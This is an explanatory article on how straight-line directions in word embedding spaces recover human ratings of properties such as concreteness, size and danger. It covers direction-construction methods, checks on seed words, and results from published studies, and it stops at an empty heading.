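# Linear directions in word embeddings as representations of psychological dimensions

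## What are word embeddings, and what is a psychological dimension?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word. A computer program calculates these numbers from a large body of text, using only which words occur near which others. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number or, equivalently, a vector from the origin to that point. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together.

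A psychological dimension is a graded property on which people rate words or things consistently, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how big a thing is, or to what extent it can be seen and touched. Psychologists developed the idea decades before word embeddings existed, to measure meaning with questionnaires. In the 2010s, researchers began to notice that words fall along certain straight lines through the space of word vectors in much the same order as people rate them.

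### How a program learns word vectors

The best-known program for the job is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described the two training schemes behind it. In the first, the continuous bag-of-words model, the program looks at the four words before a gap and the four after it, combines their vectors, and guesses the missing word. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the guess as

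P(missing word | neighbours) = Softmax(M · sum of the neighbours' vectors)

Here M is a table of weights with one row for every word in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the sum of the vectors gives a score for each word, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then adjusts the vectors and weights slightly to make the word that was actually in the gap more probable, and moves on to the next gap. The second scheme, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word in the middle. Mikolov and his co-workers used it to predict up to ten words on either side, sampling distant words less often because they are usually less related to the middle word.

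*Cup* and *mug* appear in similar contexts, so the same predictions work for both, and training moves their vectors closer together, even though nobody tells the program what any word means. This works well only with a lot of text. The Google News collection that the team used contained about six billion words and word-like units.

Word2vec gives each word in its vocabulary one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. Such a vector is a static embedding, and two other widely used programs, GloVe and fastText, also produce them. *Bank* has the same static embedding next to a river as it has next to a loan. A language model, which predicts text word by word, computes something further. The recurrent network in Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, shows the difference compactly. At each word the network computes

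s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

The term U w(t) looks up the current word's fixed vector in a table U. The term W s(t−1) carries over what the network computed at the previous word, and f maps their sum into a fixed range. The result, s(t), is a hidden state that depends on the sentence so far. Today's large language models use a different design with many layers and compute a hidden state at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). In some models, the hidden state also depends on the text that follows. A word therefore has one position in a static space, but its hidden states vary with the sentence it appears in.

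### Positions along a direction

A direction is a vector u of length one. It works like a ruler that passes through the origin of the space. To find where a word sits on the ruler one drops a perpendicular from the word's point, and the place where it lands is the word's projection. The arithmetic is a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results:

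projection of w on u = w · u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

In an invented space with two dimensions instead of 300, suppose *brick* is (3, 1), *justice* is (−1, 2), and u is (0.8, −0.6). Then *brick* projects to 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 and *justice* to −0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0. If u is meant to run from abstract to concrete, the words are in the right order.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way, regardless of length:

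cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A word's projection on u equals the word's length times its cosine with u, so the two measures can rank words differently when some vectors are much longer than others. The usual yardstick for agreement between projections and human ratings is the correlation coefficient r. It is 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when there is no linear trend, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Its square is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line fit accounts for, so an r of 0.7 still leaves about half of it unexplained.

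Researchers can find some directions without choosing a property first. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors spreads out most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, that a researcher trains on labeled examples to predict a property such as concreteness from the vectors. This tests whether the vectors contain information about the property. If the probe is linear, its weights give a direction.

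A successful probe does not show whether the information it finds affects a language model's output. Researchers usually test this by steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the model's hidden states while it runs, replacing h with h + αu for some chosen strength α, and observe how the output changes.

### Meaning as a set of scales

Psychologists drew straight lines through a space of meanings long before anyone could compute such a space from text. Their method came partly from research at Dartmouth College on people who "see" music. When asked to draw a tone that grew louder and then softer, one person drew a shape that thickened and then thinned, and another drew a colour that deepened and then faded. Students who had never had such experiences made the same kinds of drawings when asked, and 96 per cent of one group matched *loud* with *large*. Charles Osgood, a psychologist who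 took part in this research, concluded with his colleagues that people line up different kinds of experience along parallel scales, each running between two opposite adjectives.

In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) described an instrument called the semantic differential, in which a person rates a concept, such as FATHER, on a series of seven-step scales like happy to sad, hard to soft, and slow to fast. They postulated a "semantic space" in which every scale is a straight line through the origin, every concept is a point, and a rating is the point's projection on the line. Later researchers applied the same geometry to word embeddings, with points obtained in a different way.

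Many scales are nearly duplicates, so the team wanted the smallest set of independent axes. In their first large study, 100 students rated 20 concepts, such as LADY and TORNADO, on 50 scales. The researchers correlated every scale with every other and applied factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis that looks for a few axes underlying many correlated measurements. Three axes had a clear interpretation. Evaluation (good–bad, beautiful–ugly) accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings, potency (strong–weak, large–small) for about 8 per cent, and activity (fast–slow, active–passive) for about 6 per cent.

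How much evaluation dominates the other dimensions depends partly on the choice of scales. The researchers took their adjectives from the first ones that about 200 students gave in response to common nouns, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent expressed praise or blame. They acknowledged that this gave evaluation too much weight in the sample, and used Roget's Thesaurus for a later study. In a second analysis, 40 other students matched the ends of one scale with the ends of another, without rating any concepts. The correlation between the two analyses was 0.97 for the evaluation axis, 0.68 for activity and only 0.45 for potency. Both used the same 50 pairs of adjectives, so their agreement does not show that the choice of adjectives was balanced.

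Researchers still use the three axes, now called valence (how pleasant), arousal (how activating) and dominance (how much in control), and have looked for them inside language models.

### Concreteness and the rating norms

Concreteness entered psychology through research on memory. People remember concrete words more easily than abstract ones, and the Canadian psychologist Allan Paivio explained this in 1971 with his dual coding theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory says that the mind has two kinds of representation, verbal ones and mental images, held in two memory stores that work independently but interact. Clark and Paivio (1991) added that both kinds keep properties of the sensory and motor events from which they derive. *Couch* is stored in both forms and *justice* mostly in one, so people have two ways to recall *couch*. A rival account from 1988,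 the context availability theory, doesn't rely on mental images. On that view, concrete words are easier because people can readily think of a context in which to use them.

Testing such theories requires ratings for many words, which psychologists publish as norms, tables of the average human rating for each word. The most widely used concreteness norms for English come from Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman's *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (2014). More than 4,000 people recruited online rated about 63,000 words and two-word expressions from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), averaging about 25 raters per item. The researchers dropped every item that more than 15 per cent of raters did not know, which left 37,058 words and 2,896 expressions such as *zebra crossing*.

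They define concreteness as the degree to which the concept behind a word refers to something perceptible. The instructions explain that one can convey *couch* by pointing at a couch and *jump* by jumping, whereas *justice* needs other words. Raters were also told to consider all five senses and their own actions, but they did not quite do so. The ratings correlate positively with how strongly people experience a thing by sight (0.45) and touch (0.41), but negatively with how strongly they experience it by hearing (−0.26), and *deafening* scored only 1.41. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of whether something can be seen or handled than to the official definition. They are at least stable, since they correlate at 0.92 with the ratings in an older British database on the 3,935 words the two share, and the older instructions put less weight on action.

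Concreteness here means perceptibility, as it does in the norms. In everyday English, "concrete" can also mean specific, as in a concrete proposal, and some writers call *poodle* more concrete than *animal* because it covers fewer things. Perceptibility and specificity often go together, but not always. The word *animal* is general even though animals are visible, and *subjunctive* is highly specific even though it names something that cannot be seen. A direction in embedding space may not separate the two properties.

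Average ratings can also misrepresent the raters' judgments. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, showed that this happens for nearly every word in the middle of the scale. A mean of 3, for example, can come from raters who split between 1 and 5. Some of this splitting must be due to words with several meanings, because most rating studies show each word on its own and leave the rater to pick a sense, as Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues pointed out in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings*. Static embeddings have a similar defect, since they blend all the uses of a word into one vector. There is no reason to expect the raters and the text to blend the senses in the same proportions.

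The same three researchers had already compiled norms for valence, arousal and dominance, covering 13,915 English words on a scale from 1 to 9. For these norms, raters reported how they themselves felt while reading each word. When the raters are split in half, the two halves' average ratings correlate at 0.91 for valence, 0.77 for dominance and 0.69 for arousal. Disagreement among raters limits how closely any direction could match the ratings, so a weaker fit for arousal than for valence may not be due to the embedding.

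### From king and queen to directions

People began looking for directions after Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the recurrent network's word vectors, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gave a point very close to *queen*. They explained this by proposing that each relation between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset, so the step from *man* to *woman* is about the same as the step from *king* to *queen*. On 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "*good* is to *better* as *rough* is to what?", their best vectors produced the right word 39.6 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of one per cent of the time.

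The arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because the standard procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction on a standard test set, using word2vec vectors, and found that the nearest word to the computed point was the starting word (*king* in the example) in 93 per cent of cases. Even with the restriction, part of the success does not depend on offsets. With one set of vectors, the full method got 60 per cent right, while taking the starting word's nearest neighbour got 24 per cent right overall and 70 per cent on plurals. The offsets do help, but *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the main problem to the offsets themselves, which are not similar enough from pair to pair for the arithmetic to work.

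Ordering words along a line requires less than vector arithmetic does. Adding the step from *small* to *big* to *pebble* does not have to give exactly *boulder*, as long as *boulder* lies further along the line than *pebble*. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) projected word vectors onto the line from *small* to *big* for size and from *safe* to *dangerous* for danger. Positions on these two lines can show that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ in danger, which the overall closeness of their vectors cannot. They report that the method recovers human judgements across a range of categories and properties. In *On the Geometry of Concreteness*, Wartena (2022) found a clear direction for concreteness in English and German embeddings, but adding or subtracting it does not turn one word into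 another as readily as the gender offset does, so a direction can evidently order words without supporting arithmetic equally well.

The claim examined here is only about order. For a given psychological dimension, there is a direction u in the embedding space such that the projections w · u rank words w in roughly the same order as people's average ratings. This has to hold for words that weren't used to find u, because u has 300 adjustable components, and they can nearly always be chosen to reproduce the ratings of 300 words exactly, even if the ratings are random.

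## How is a direction for a psychological dimension computed?

Directions in an embedding space are unlabeled, so researchers who want one for a dimension such as concreteness or danger have to construct it, usually from words whose place on that dimension they already know. The four common methods produce similar directions on tidy data but can produce very different ones on real data.

### Four constructions

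Computing a direction requires words for both ends of the dimension, as Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024) explain in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*. A vector averaged only from words for poverty will also lie close to *rich* and *wealth*, because people use words like *money* when they talk about poverty or wealth. Subtracting the vector for one end from the vector for the other cancels much of what the two share.

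The most common construction averages the differences between seed words, which are hand-picked opposites. For danger, Grand and colleagues set *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* against *safe*, *harmless* and *calm*. If p₁ … pₖ are the vectors of the seeds at one end and n₁ … nₖ those at the other, then

d = (1/k) · [(p₁ − n₁) + (p₂ − n₂) + … + (pₖ − nₖ)]

and dividing d by its length gives the direction u. Any single difference is unreliable, since *deadly* and *calm* differ in much besides danger. Averaging several should make those other differences cancel.

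A difference of means uses two groups of words that need not be opposites of one another, typically words from the top and bottom of a table of rating norms:

d = (average vector of the high-rated words) − (average vector of the low-rated words)

Averaging the differences between paired words gives the same direction d as subtracting the average of one set of words from the average of the other. Pairing *deadly* with *calm* or with *safe* therefore gives the same d, as long as one does not rescale the individual differences first. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, subtract the averages of opposing sets of adjectives, partly because they then don't have to match the adjectives in pairs.

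One can also pool the two groups and take the first principal component. This is the direction u that maximises

Σ ((wᵢ − m) · u)²

where wᵢ is the vector of word i and m is the average of all the vectors. There are no ratings in this formula. The researcher is betting that the contrast between the groups is the largest source of variation among these particular words, and needs the ratings only afterwards, to decide which end of the line is the concrete one.

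Regression uses the rating of every word, including those in the middle of the scale. It looks for a constant a and a vector of weights b that make the predicted ratings a + b · wᵢ as close as possible to the actual ratings yᵢ. With squared error, the quantity to minimise is

Σ (yᵢ − a − b · wᵢ)²

and b divided by its length is the direction. Squaring gives great influence to the few words that fit worst. The Huber loss limits this by treating small errors as squares and large ones as straight lines. For an error r and a chosen threshold δ, it is

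½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − ½δ) otherwise

With δ = 1, the Huber loss for an error of 4 rating points is 3.5, compared with 8 under ½r². The smaller loss can help when a word's vector is inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the dimension. For example, the vector for *mammoth* blends the animal with the adjective meaning "huge".

To stop a regression from memorising a small set of ratings, researchers add a penalty on large weights or first reduce the vectors to a few principal components. Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues note in *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* that a regression method relating the meaning of texts to traits on which people differ has had no systematic rule for how many components to keep. This leaves analysts free to make choices that can affect the result.

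### An invented example

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions and contains these made-up vectors:

| Word | Vector | Group |
|---|---|---|
| *chair* | (3, 1) | concrete |
| *apple* | (2, 2) | concrete |
| *justice* | (−2, 1) | abstract |
| *idea* | (−1, 2) | abstract |

The concrete words average (2.5, 1.5) and the abstract words (−1.5, 1.5). The difference of means is (4, 0), so the direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). A new word, *school*, at (0.5, 2), has a projection of 0.5, halfway between the projections of the two group averages, 2.5 and −1.5. Its cosine with the direction is 0.24, because its length is about 2.06 and most of that lies along the second coordinate.

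The other methods give the same direction. The seed pairs *chair*–*justice* and *apple*–*idea* have differences of (5, 0) and (3, 0), which average to (4, 0). Pairing *chair* with *idea* and *apple* with *justice* gives (4, −1) and (4, 1), which have the same average, though using only one of these pairs would give a tilted direction. The variance of the four words is 17 times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is also (1, 0). A least-squares regression on ratings of 5 for the concrete words and 1 for the abstract words gives weights of (0.94, 0), which point the same way.

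Now swap the second coordinates of *chair* and *apple*, so that *chair* is (3, 2) and *apple* is (2, 1). The group averages do not change, and neither does the difference of means. But the regression now finds a perfect solution,

rating = 4 + (first coordinate) − (second coordinate)

which gives 5 for both concrete words and 1 for both abstract ones. Its direction is (1, −1) divided by its length, 45 degrees away from the difference of means. *School* gets a predicted rating of 2.5, on the abstract side of the midpoint. The first principal component tilts by about 4 degrees in the opposite sense.

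The reason is that in the altered example the two coordinates rise together within each group. The second coordinate on its own has nothing to do with concreteness, since both groups average 1.5 on it. Yet it predicts how far a word's first coordinate lies above or below its group's average, and subtracting it removes that irrelevant variation. In general, the least-squares weights are

b = C⁻¹c

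where C is the table of variances and covariances of the coordinates, and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the ratings. When the ratings take only two values, c points exactly along the difference of means. Regression therefore takes the difference of means and multiplies it by C⁻¹, which corrects for correlations and unequal variances among the coordinates. If one whitens the vectors first, meaning that one transforms them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two constructions coincide.

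The better direction depends on what it will be used for. Regression is suited to predicting ratings, provided there are enough rated words. The difference of means is simpler and describes where concrete words lie on average relative to abstract ones. How much the two directions differ for concreteness in a real embedding has to be measured.

### Choosing and checking seed words

A direction computed from seed words depends heavily on which words are chosen. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers that measured social bias in text, seven of which had reused sets from earlier work. To test the effect of the choice, they imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than another. They measured how close six published lists of words for women lay to a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave similar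 results in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in embeddings trained on reviews of history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used.

Adding seed words automatically is also risky. Lucy and colleagues describe a method that expands each seed with its nearest neighbours in the embedding. For a scale from *green* to *experienced*, the neighbours of *green* include *red*, although *green* here means *inexperienced*.

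The way words are paired does not change the average difference, but it does affect a variant that computes the first principal component of the differences within pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this variant in 2016 to find a gender direction. In the original toy example, the pairs *chair*–*justice* and *apple*–*idea* differ only along one line, so one component captures all the variation. With the pairs *chair*–*idea* and *apple*–*justice*, it captures 94 per cent. Antoniak and Mimno saw a much stronger effect in vectors trained on New York Times articles. Pairs such as *he*–*she* and *man*–*woman* gave a single dominant component, which disappeared when they shuffled the pairing. With pairs for social class, such as *richest*–*poorest*, the first component explained more of the variation after shuffling than before. A large share of explained variance is therefore poor evidence that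 the pairs are good.

They proposed a coherence score as a check. It ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with the direction and compares the average rank R₁ of one seed set with the average rank R₂ of the other:

coherence = |R₁ − R₂|, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Seed sets for career and family scored 0.93. A published pair of lists of surnames for Black and white Americans scored 0.05, as expected, since *Harris* and *Robinson* appear in both. The score detects lists that fail to contrast, but a high score shows only that the two lists are easy to tell apart. Among the sets that Antoniak and Mimno generated automatically, one of the highest-scoring pairs, at about 1.0, was *mile, miles, yards, yard, feet* against *example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand*, which is not a psychological dimension.

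The coherence check is also somewhat circular, because the score ranks the seeds on a direction that the seeds themselves define. Lucy and colleagues avoid this by removing one adjective from each end, building the axis from the rest, and computing the cosine between each removed adjective and the axis. The cosine should be positive for a word from the positive end and negative for a word from the negative end. They average these cosines for each end, reversing the sign at the negative end, and count an axis as consistent if neither average is below zero.

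They tried this on 723 pairs of opposing adjective sets from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using GloVe vectors. Only 503 passed, although the test is lenient. The pairs *east*–*west* and *left-handed*–*right-handed* were among the worst, and the researchers suggest they may be hard to learn from text alone. They got somewhat better axes from BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They used only sentences in which BERT gave the adjective's synonyms a higher probability than its antonyms, and they standardised the coordinates. This raised the average cosine from 0.101 to 0.133, though the number of consistent axes barely changed, at 512.

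Researchers can also check whether the seed pairs point the same way. In *Forging Better Axes* (2023), Boutyline and Johnston use a measure called PairDir, which scores each pair by how parallel its difference is to those of the other pairs. They found that PairDir explains the accuracy of an axis better than other reliability measures do. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial for the text-analysis package text2map, applies PairDir to eight published pairs for a scale from soft to hard, using vectors trained on Google News. *Soft*–*hard* scores 0.30 and *softest*–*hardest* 0.26, but *delicate*–*dense* scores about zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the common direction.

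To fix this, Boutyline and Johnston replaced *delicate* with each of roughly 100,000 words in turn, kept the 100 highest scorers, and chose among them by eye. The last step is essential because a high-ranking word can make little sense as a partner. Among the 100 random substitutes tested in the tutorial, the highest-scoring partner for *dense* is *vomitous*, which scores only 0.06 but still higher than *delicate*.

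Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, simulate a series of documents that starts with mostly seed words, which sociologists call anchors, and includes more and more unrelated words. They regress each document's similarity to the direction on a score for how much of the document consists of seed words. The slope is the reliability coefficient. If it is close to zero, filling a text with seed words hardly moves the text along the direction they are supposed to define. Unlike PairDir, the coefficient also works for a concept that has only one word list and no opposite. The team validated it against word lists scored by experts and crowds, and against social media posts annotated by experts.

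Even with fixed seeds, a word's position can change with the scoring rule. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, treated word embeddings much as a psychologist treats a questionnaire. They compared three rules for 23 gendered pairs, two of which are

cos(w, p) − cos(w, n)  and  w · (p − n) / ‖p − n‖

The first rule compares the word with each seed separately, the second is the projection described above, and the third counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean toward each end of the dimension. Retraining the embeddings from different random starting values changed the scores little. Across target words, the scores from the three rules correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92, but a stricter measure of agreement was low for most words and most pairs. The choice between cosine and projection therefore deserves as much attention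 as the choice of seeds.

### Fitting the direction to ratings

None of these checks compares the direction with human ratings. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, use ratings to construct the direction in the first place. They look for a vector f such that a word's position along it rises in step with its rating y, and they minimise

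J_fit = Σ (wᵢ · f − c·yᵢ − b)²

where c and b are constants that convert ratings into positions. If people rate *dolphin* 2.1 for danger and *tiger* 4.9, then *dolphin* should sit at 2.1c + b and *tiger* at 4.9c + b.

They bring in seed words in two ways. One adds the seeds to the list of rated words, with invented ratings slightly beyond the highest and lowest real ones. The other adds a penalty when f turns away from the ordinary seed direction d:

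J = α·J_fit + (1 − α)·(1 − cos(d, f))

Here α sets the balance between ratings and seeds. The best values for GloVe vectors were 0.02 and 0.05. Ratings could still matter at such small values, because a sum of squared errors can be far larger than a cosine.

Fitting the direction uses some of the rated words and leaves few for testing, so the researchers chose a measure that works with small samples. Pairwise rank accuracy is the share of word pairs that the direction puts in the same order as the human ratings, so guessing gives about 0.5. Their extended version also compares each test word with each training word. With 50 animals, 10 of them held out for testing, this adds 400 comparisons to the 45 among the test words.

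For object properties they used the ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected for nine categories, among them animals, clothing, sports and cities, on properties such as size, danger, cost and speed. They set aside six combinations of category and property for tuning and tested on the other 50. For style they used 1,160 words with ratings for complexity and 1,274 for formality, and five seed pairs for each, such as *work*–*employment* for complexity and *test*–*verify* for formality. They repeated everything with vectors from BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, averaging a word's hidden states over about ten sentences. Their extended rank accuracies with GloVe vectors were:

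| Method | Object properties | Complexity | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed words only | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ratings only | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ratings, seeds as extra words | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Ratings, seed direction | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Ratings, seeds in both roles | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Word frequency alone | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Using the seeds in both roles did best on object properties with all three kinds of vectors, scoring 0.71 with BERT and 0.69 with RoBERTa. It improved on seeds alone in all 50 combinations. The gain was largest where seeds alone did worst, averaging 27 percentage points in the worst fifth of cases and under 2 in the best fifth. For the speed of sports, accuracy rose from 0.46, no better than guessing, to 0.78. For the gender of first names, it was 0.87 either way. On formality and complexity, where seeds alone already did well, the method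 improved results little with BERT and slightly lowered them with GloVe.

Directions fitted to ratings alone performed badly, which Erk and Apidianaki attribute to overfitting. To test this, they shuffled the object ratings among the words and fitted again. The fit was perfect every time, as expected with only about 50 words. This explanation applies less easily to complexity, where each fit used more than 900 words, because a direction with 300 components cannot reproduce 900 shuffled ratings. The loss is a likelier cause there. If c and b are free to vary, J_fit reaches its minimum of zero when f, c and b are all zero, so it does little to tie the direction to the ratings. Ordinary regression avoids this problem because it predicts the ratings themselves.

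The extended measure also inflates the scores of directions that use ratings. Suppose a model places each training word exactly at its rating and every new word in the middle. It will still correctly order about three quarters of the pairs of a new word and a training word, because most training words lie either above both the new word's true position and the middle or below both. The proper benchmark for the 0.80 is therefore closer to 0.7 than to 0.5. The prediction errors also suggest that the measure overstates performance. The researchers standardised the ratings, so guessing the average for every word gives a mean squared error of about 1. For object properties, the combined method had an error of 0.7 with GloVe, but 2.0 with BERT and 1.9 with RoBERTa, which is worse than guessing the average. With style ratings, its error was never below 1.2.

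*Rating-based property axes*, by Neu, Dillon and Erk, provides a fairer comparison because it also reports accuracy on the test words alone. On that measure, with the same object ratings but a different set of GloVe vectors, seeds scored 0.629 and the combined method 0.701, a gain of about seven points. On the extended measure they scored 0.631 and 0.779, so about half of the apparent improvement came from comparisons with words that the model had already seen.

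Their own method does away with seeds. Since researchers mostly want a direction to put words in order, Neu and colleagues fit it to the order of the ratings and disregard their exact values. For each pair in which people rated word b above word a, the loss is

max(0, m − (position of b) + (position of a))

This is zero when b lies at least a margin m beyond a, and otherwise grows as b falls further short of that margin. They set m to a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation and used 300 pairs of words whose ratings differed by at least m. Without any seeds, this method scored 0.703 on the test words, the same as the combined method, and 0.797 on the extended measure.

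The more informative test used ratings of 1,200 concrete nouns for six aspects of animacy, such as being alive, being able to think and being likely to move. This was enough words to compute ordinary correlations with ratings of held-out nouns. Across the six aspects, the average correlation was 0.789 for the ranking loss and 0.05 for Erk and Apidianaki's loss without seeds. For the ability to think, the detailed results list 0.024 for the ranking loss and 0.809 for the other, but they match the published averages only if those two numbers are swapped, so the tables almost certainly contain an error. The older loss failed almost completely even with about 960 training nouns, which is further evidence that having too few rated words cannot fully explain its poor results.

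Neu and colleagues then used the directions to score verbs, which people find awkward to rate this way. The highest-scoring verbs, such as *emigrated* and *graduate*, had to do with living things. But they also included *rat*, *soldier* and *marshal*, which the program had treated as verbs and which probably scored high because they are also used as nouns.

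## How closely do positions along these directions match human ratings?

Grand and colleagues compared directions made from seed words with human ratings that were not used to make them. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by danger and clothing by wealth. Positions along the directions closely matched the ratings for some combinations and did not match them at all for others.

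### The semantic projection study

Grand and colleagues chose nine categories, most with 50 members, and 17 properties. They paired categories with properties partly by their own judgement and partly by asking 50 people how likely they would be to describe, say, an animal as large or small. For each combination, 25 people then rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider's ends were labelled with the seed words, so size ran from "small, little or tiny" to "large, big or huge". The team rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, and removed the occasional rater who disagreed with everyone else. They also dropped four of their original 56 combinations, such as cities by temperature, because raters hardly agreed.

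The word vectors came from GloVe, trained on about 42 billion words of web text. Three seed words at each end make nine pairs, and the direction was the average of the nine difference vectors. These differences were only loosely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.533 (about 58 degrees) between each one and the mean of the other eight. Part of that alignment arises because the nine differences reuse the same six words. Six word vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would give 0.43. Differences belonging to separate properties had an average cosine of only 0.095.

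Grand and colleagues compared projections with ratings in two ways. One was the correlation coefficient r, which a few extreme items can inflate. The other was pairwise order consistency, which Erk and Apidianaki call pairwise rank accuracy. It ignores how far apart two items are, and it is a rescaled version of a common statistic, Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

tau = 2 × (share of pairs in the right order) − 1

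so guessing gives a tau of 0.

The median correlation over the 52 combinations was 0.47, and 25 of them exceeded 0.5. The middle half of the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.65. The median order consistency was 65 per cent, equivalent to a tau of about 0.3. In a comparison with 10,000 random reshufflings of the items, 32 combinations did better than chance on both measures.

The best result was for first names by gender, with a correlation (r) of 0.94 and 87 per cent of pairs in the right order. This is partly because the researchers chose names with a wide spread, using 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones. Sorting the names into those three groups, in random order within each, would already put about 83 per cent of pairs in the right order. The lowest correlations were −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by location (indoors or outdoors).

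### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that disagreement among raters allows. Grand and colleagues split the raters of each combination into two halves and correlated the halves' averages, which gave a median of 0.94. They then adjusted each result by this split-half reliability s:

adjusted r = √(r² / s²)

The median correlation was 0.47, or 0.52 after adjusting for disagreement among raters. Squaring these figures gives 22 per cent of all the variation in the ratings and 27 per cent of the variation that a perfect method could explain. The adjustment is small because the raters agreed so well, but it is slightly generous. Psychologists usually divide by the square root of the reliability, because only the ratings contain rater noise. That would put the median between 0.47 and 0.52.

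The same adjustment is more misleading for order consistency. Dividing the typical direction's 65 per cent by a ceiling of 88 per cent gives 74 per cent, but guessing would score 57 per cent on that scale. The typical direction covers about two fifths of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

Rater disagreement does not explain the failures either. On some properties, the projections matched the ratings poorly even though the raters agreed with one another. Across the 52 combinations, the correlation between rater agreement and projection fit was 0.39 using r as the measure of fit and 0.17 using order consistency.

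### One end of the scale is not enough

Grand and colleagues tested whether the words at one end of a scale are enough to define a direction, without subtracting the opposite end. They projected the items onto the average of *large*, *big* and *huge* alone, and separately onto the average of *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and did the equivalent for every other property. The median correlation with human ratings fell to 0.06 and the order consistency to 53 per cent. Even when they used whichever end fitted the ratings better, a choice that favours the single-end method, it did significantly worse than the difference.

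A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write the two ends as a shared part s plus or minus a contrast d:

p = s + d and n = s − d

If s is the average of the vectors for *big* and *small* and d is half their difference, the dot products of a word w with the two vectors are w · s + w · d and w · s − w · d. *Big* and *small* occur in similar sentences, so s is large and their vectors don't lie on opposite sides of the origin. Animals can differ more in how strongly they are associated with size in general than in whether they are associated with *big* or *small*, and ranking them by *big* alone then mostly ranks them by w · s. Subtracting the two dot products removes w · s and leaves 2(w · d), which contains the information about size.

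### Extreme items and other embeddings

A few extreme items could produce a good correlation on their own, even if the projections put everything in between in no particular order. For example, *whale* may often occur near *huge* and *mouse* near *tiny*. The researchers therefore took the 32 combinations that had beaten chance and removed the highest-rated and lowest-rated items, two at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and order consistency, the share of pairs ordered correctly, fell from 73 to 66 per cent. Agreement among raters also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, because people are less sure about items in the middle. The researchers found no significant difference between the rates at which the correlation and rater agreement declined, but this is weak reassurance because the correlation fell by 0.14 and agreement by 0.05. The better evidence is that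 the projections still ordered two thirds of the remaining pairs correctly.

The researchers repeated the study with four other sources of word vectors, including BERT and the earlier model ELMo, which both compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in.

| Vectors | Median r | Median r, adjusted for rater noise | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.52 | 65% |
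| BERT | 0.42 | 0.44 | 65% |
| fastText | 0.41 | 0.44 | 64% |
| word2vec | 0.33 | 0.35 | 62% |
| ELMo | 0.26 | 0.31 | 59% |

The five differ considerably in r, though all do better than guessing. Much larger models do better still. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median rank correlation of 0.82 for Llama 3 70B on the same 52 combinations. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also compares seed directions in such models with human ratings.

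It is unclear why some combinations fail. Gender and danger worked for every category that Grand and colleagues paired them with, and size worked for animals and mythological creatures. Intelligence worked for only some categories, so the failures are not confined to visible properties. Grand and colleagues suggest that a property may be hard to learn from text if speakers don't use consistent words for it or rarely write about it. Neither suggestion easily explains why a property would work for one category and fail for another, since the seed words are the same for both. The choice of seed words may still be part of the problem. For animals by intelligence, Erk and Apidianaki got 0.48 from seeds alone and 0.79 after adding ratings, though their extended measure exaggerates such gains.

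### Which dimensions work best

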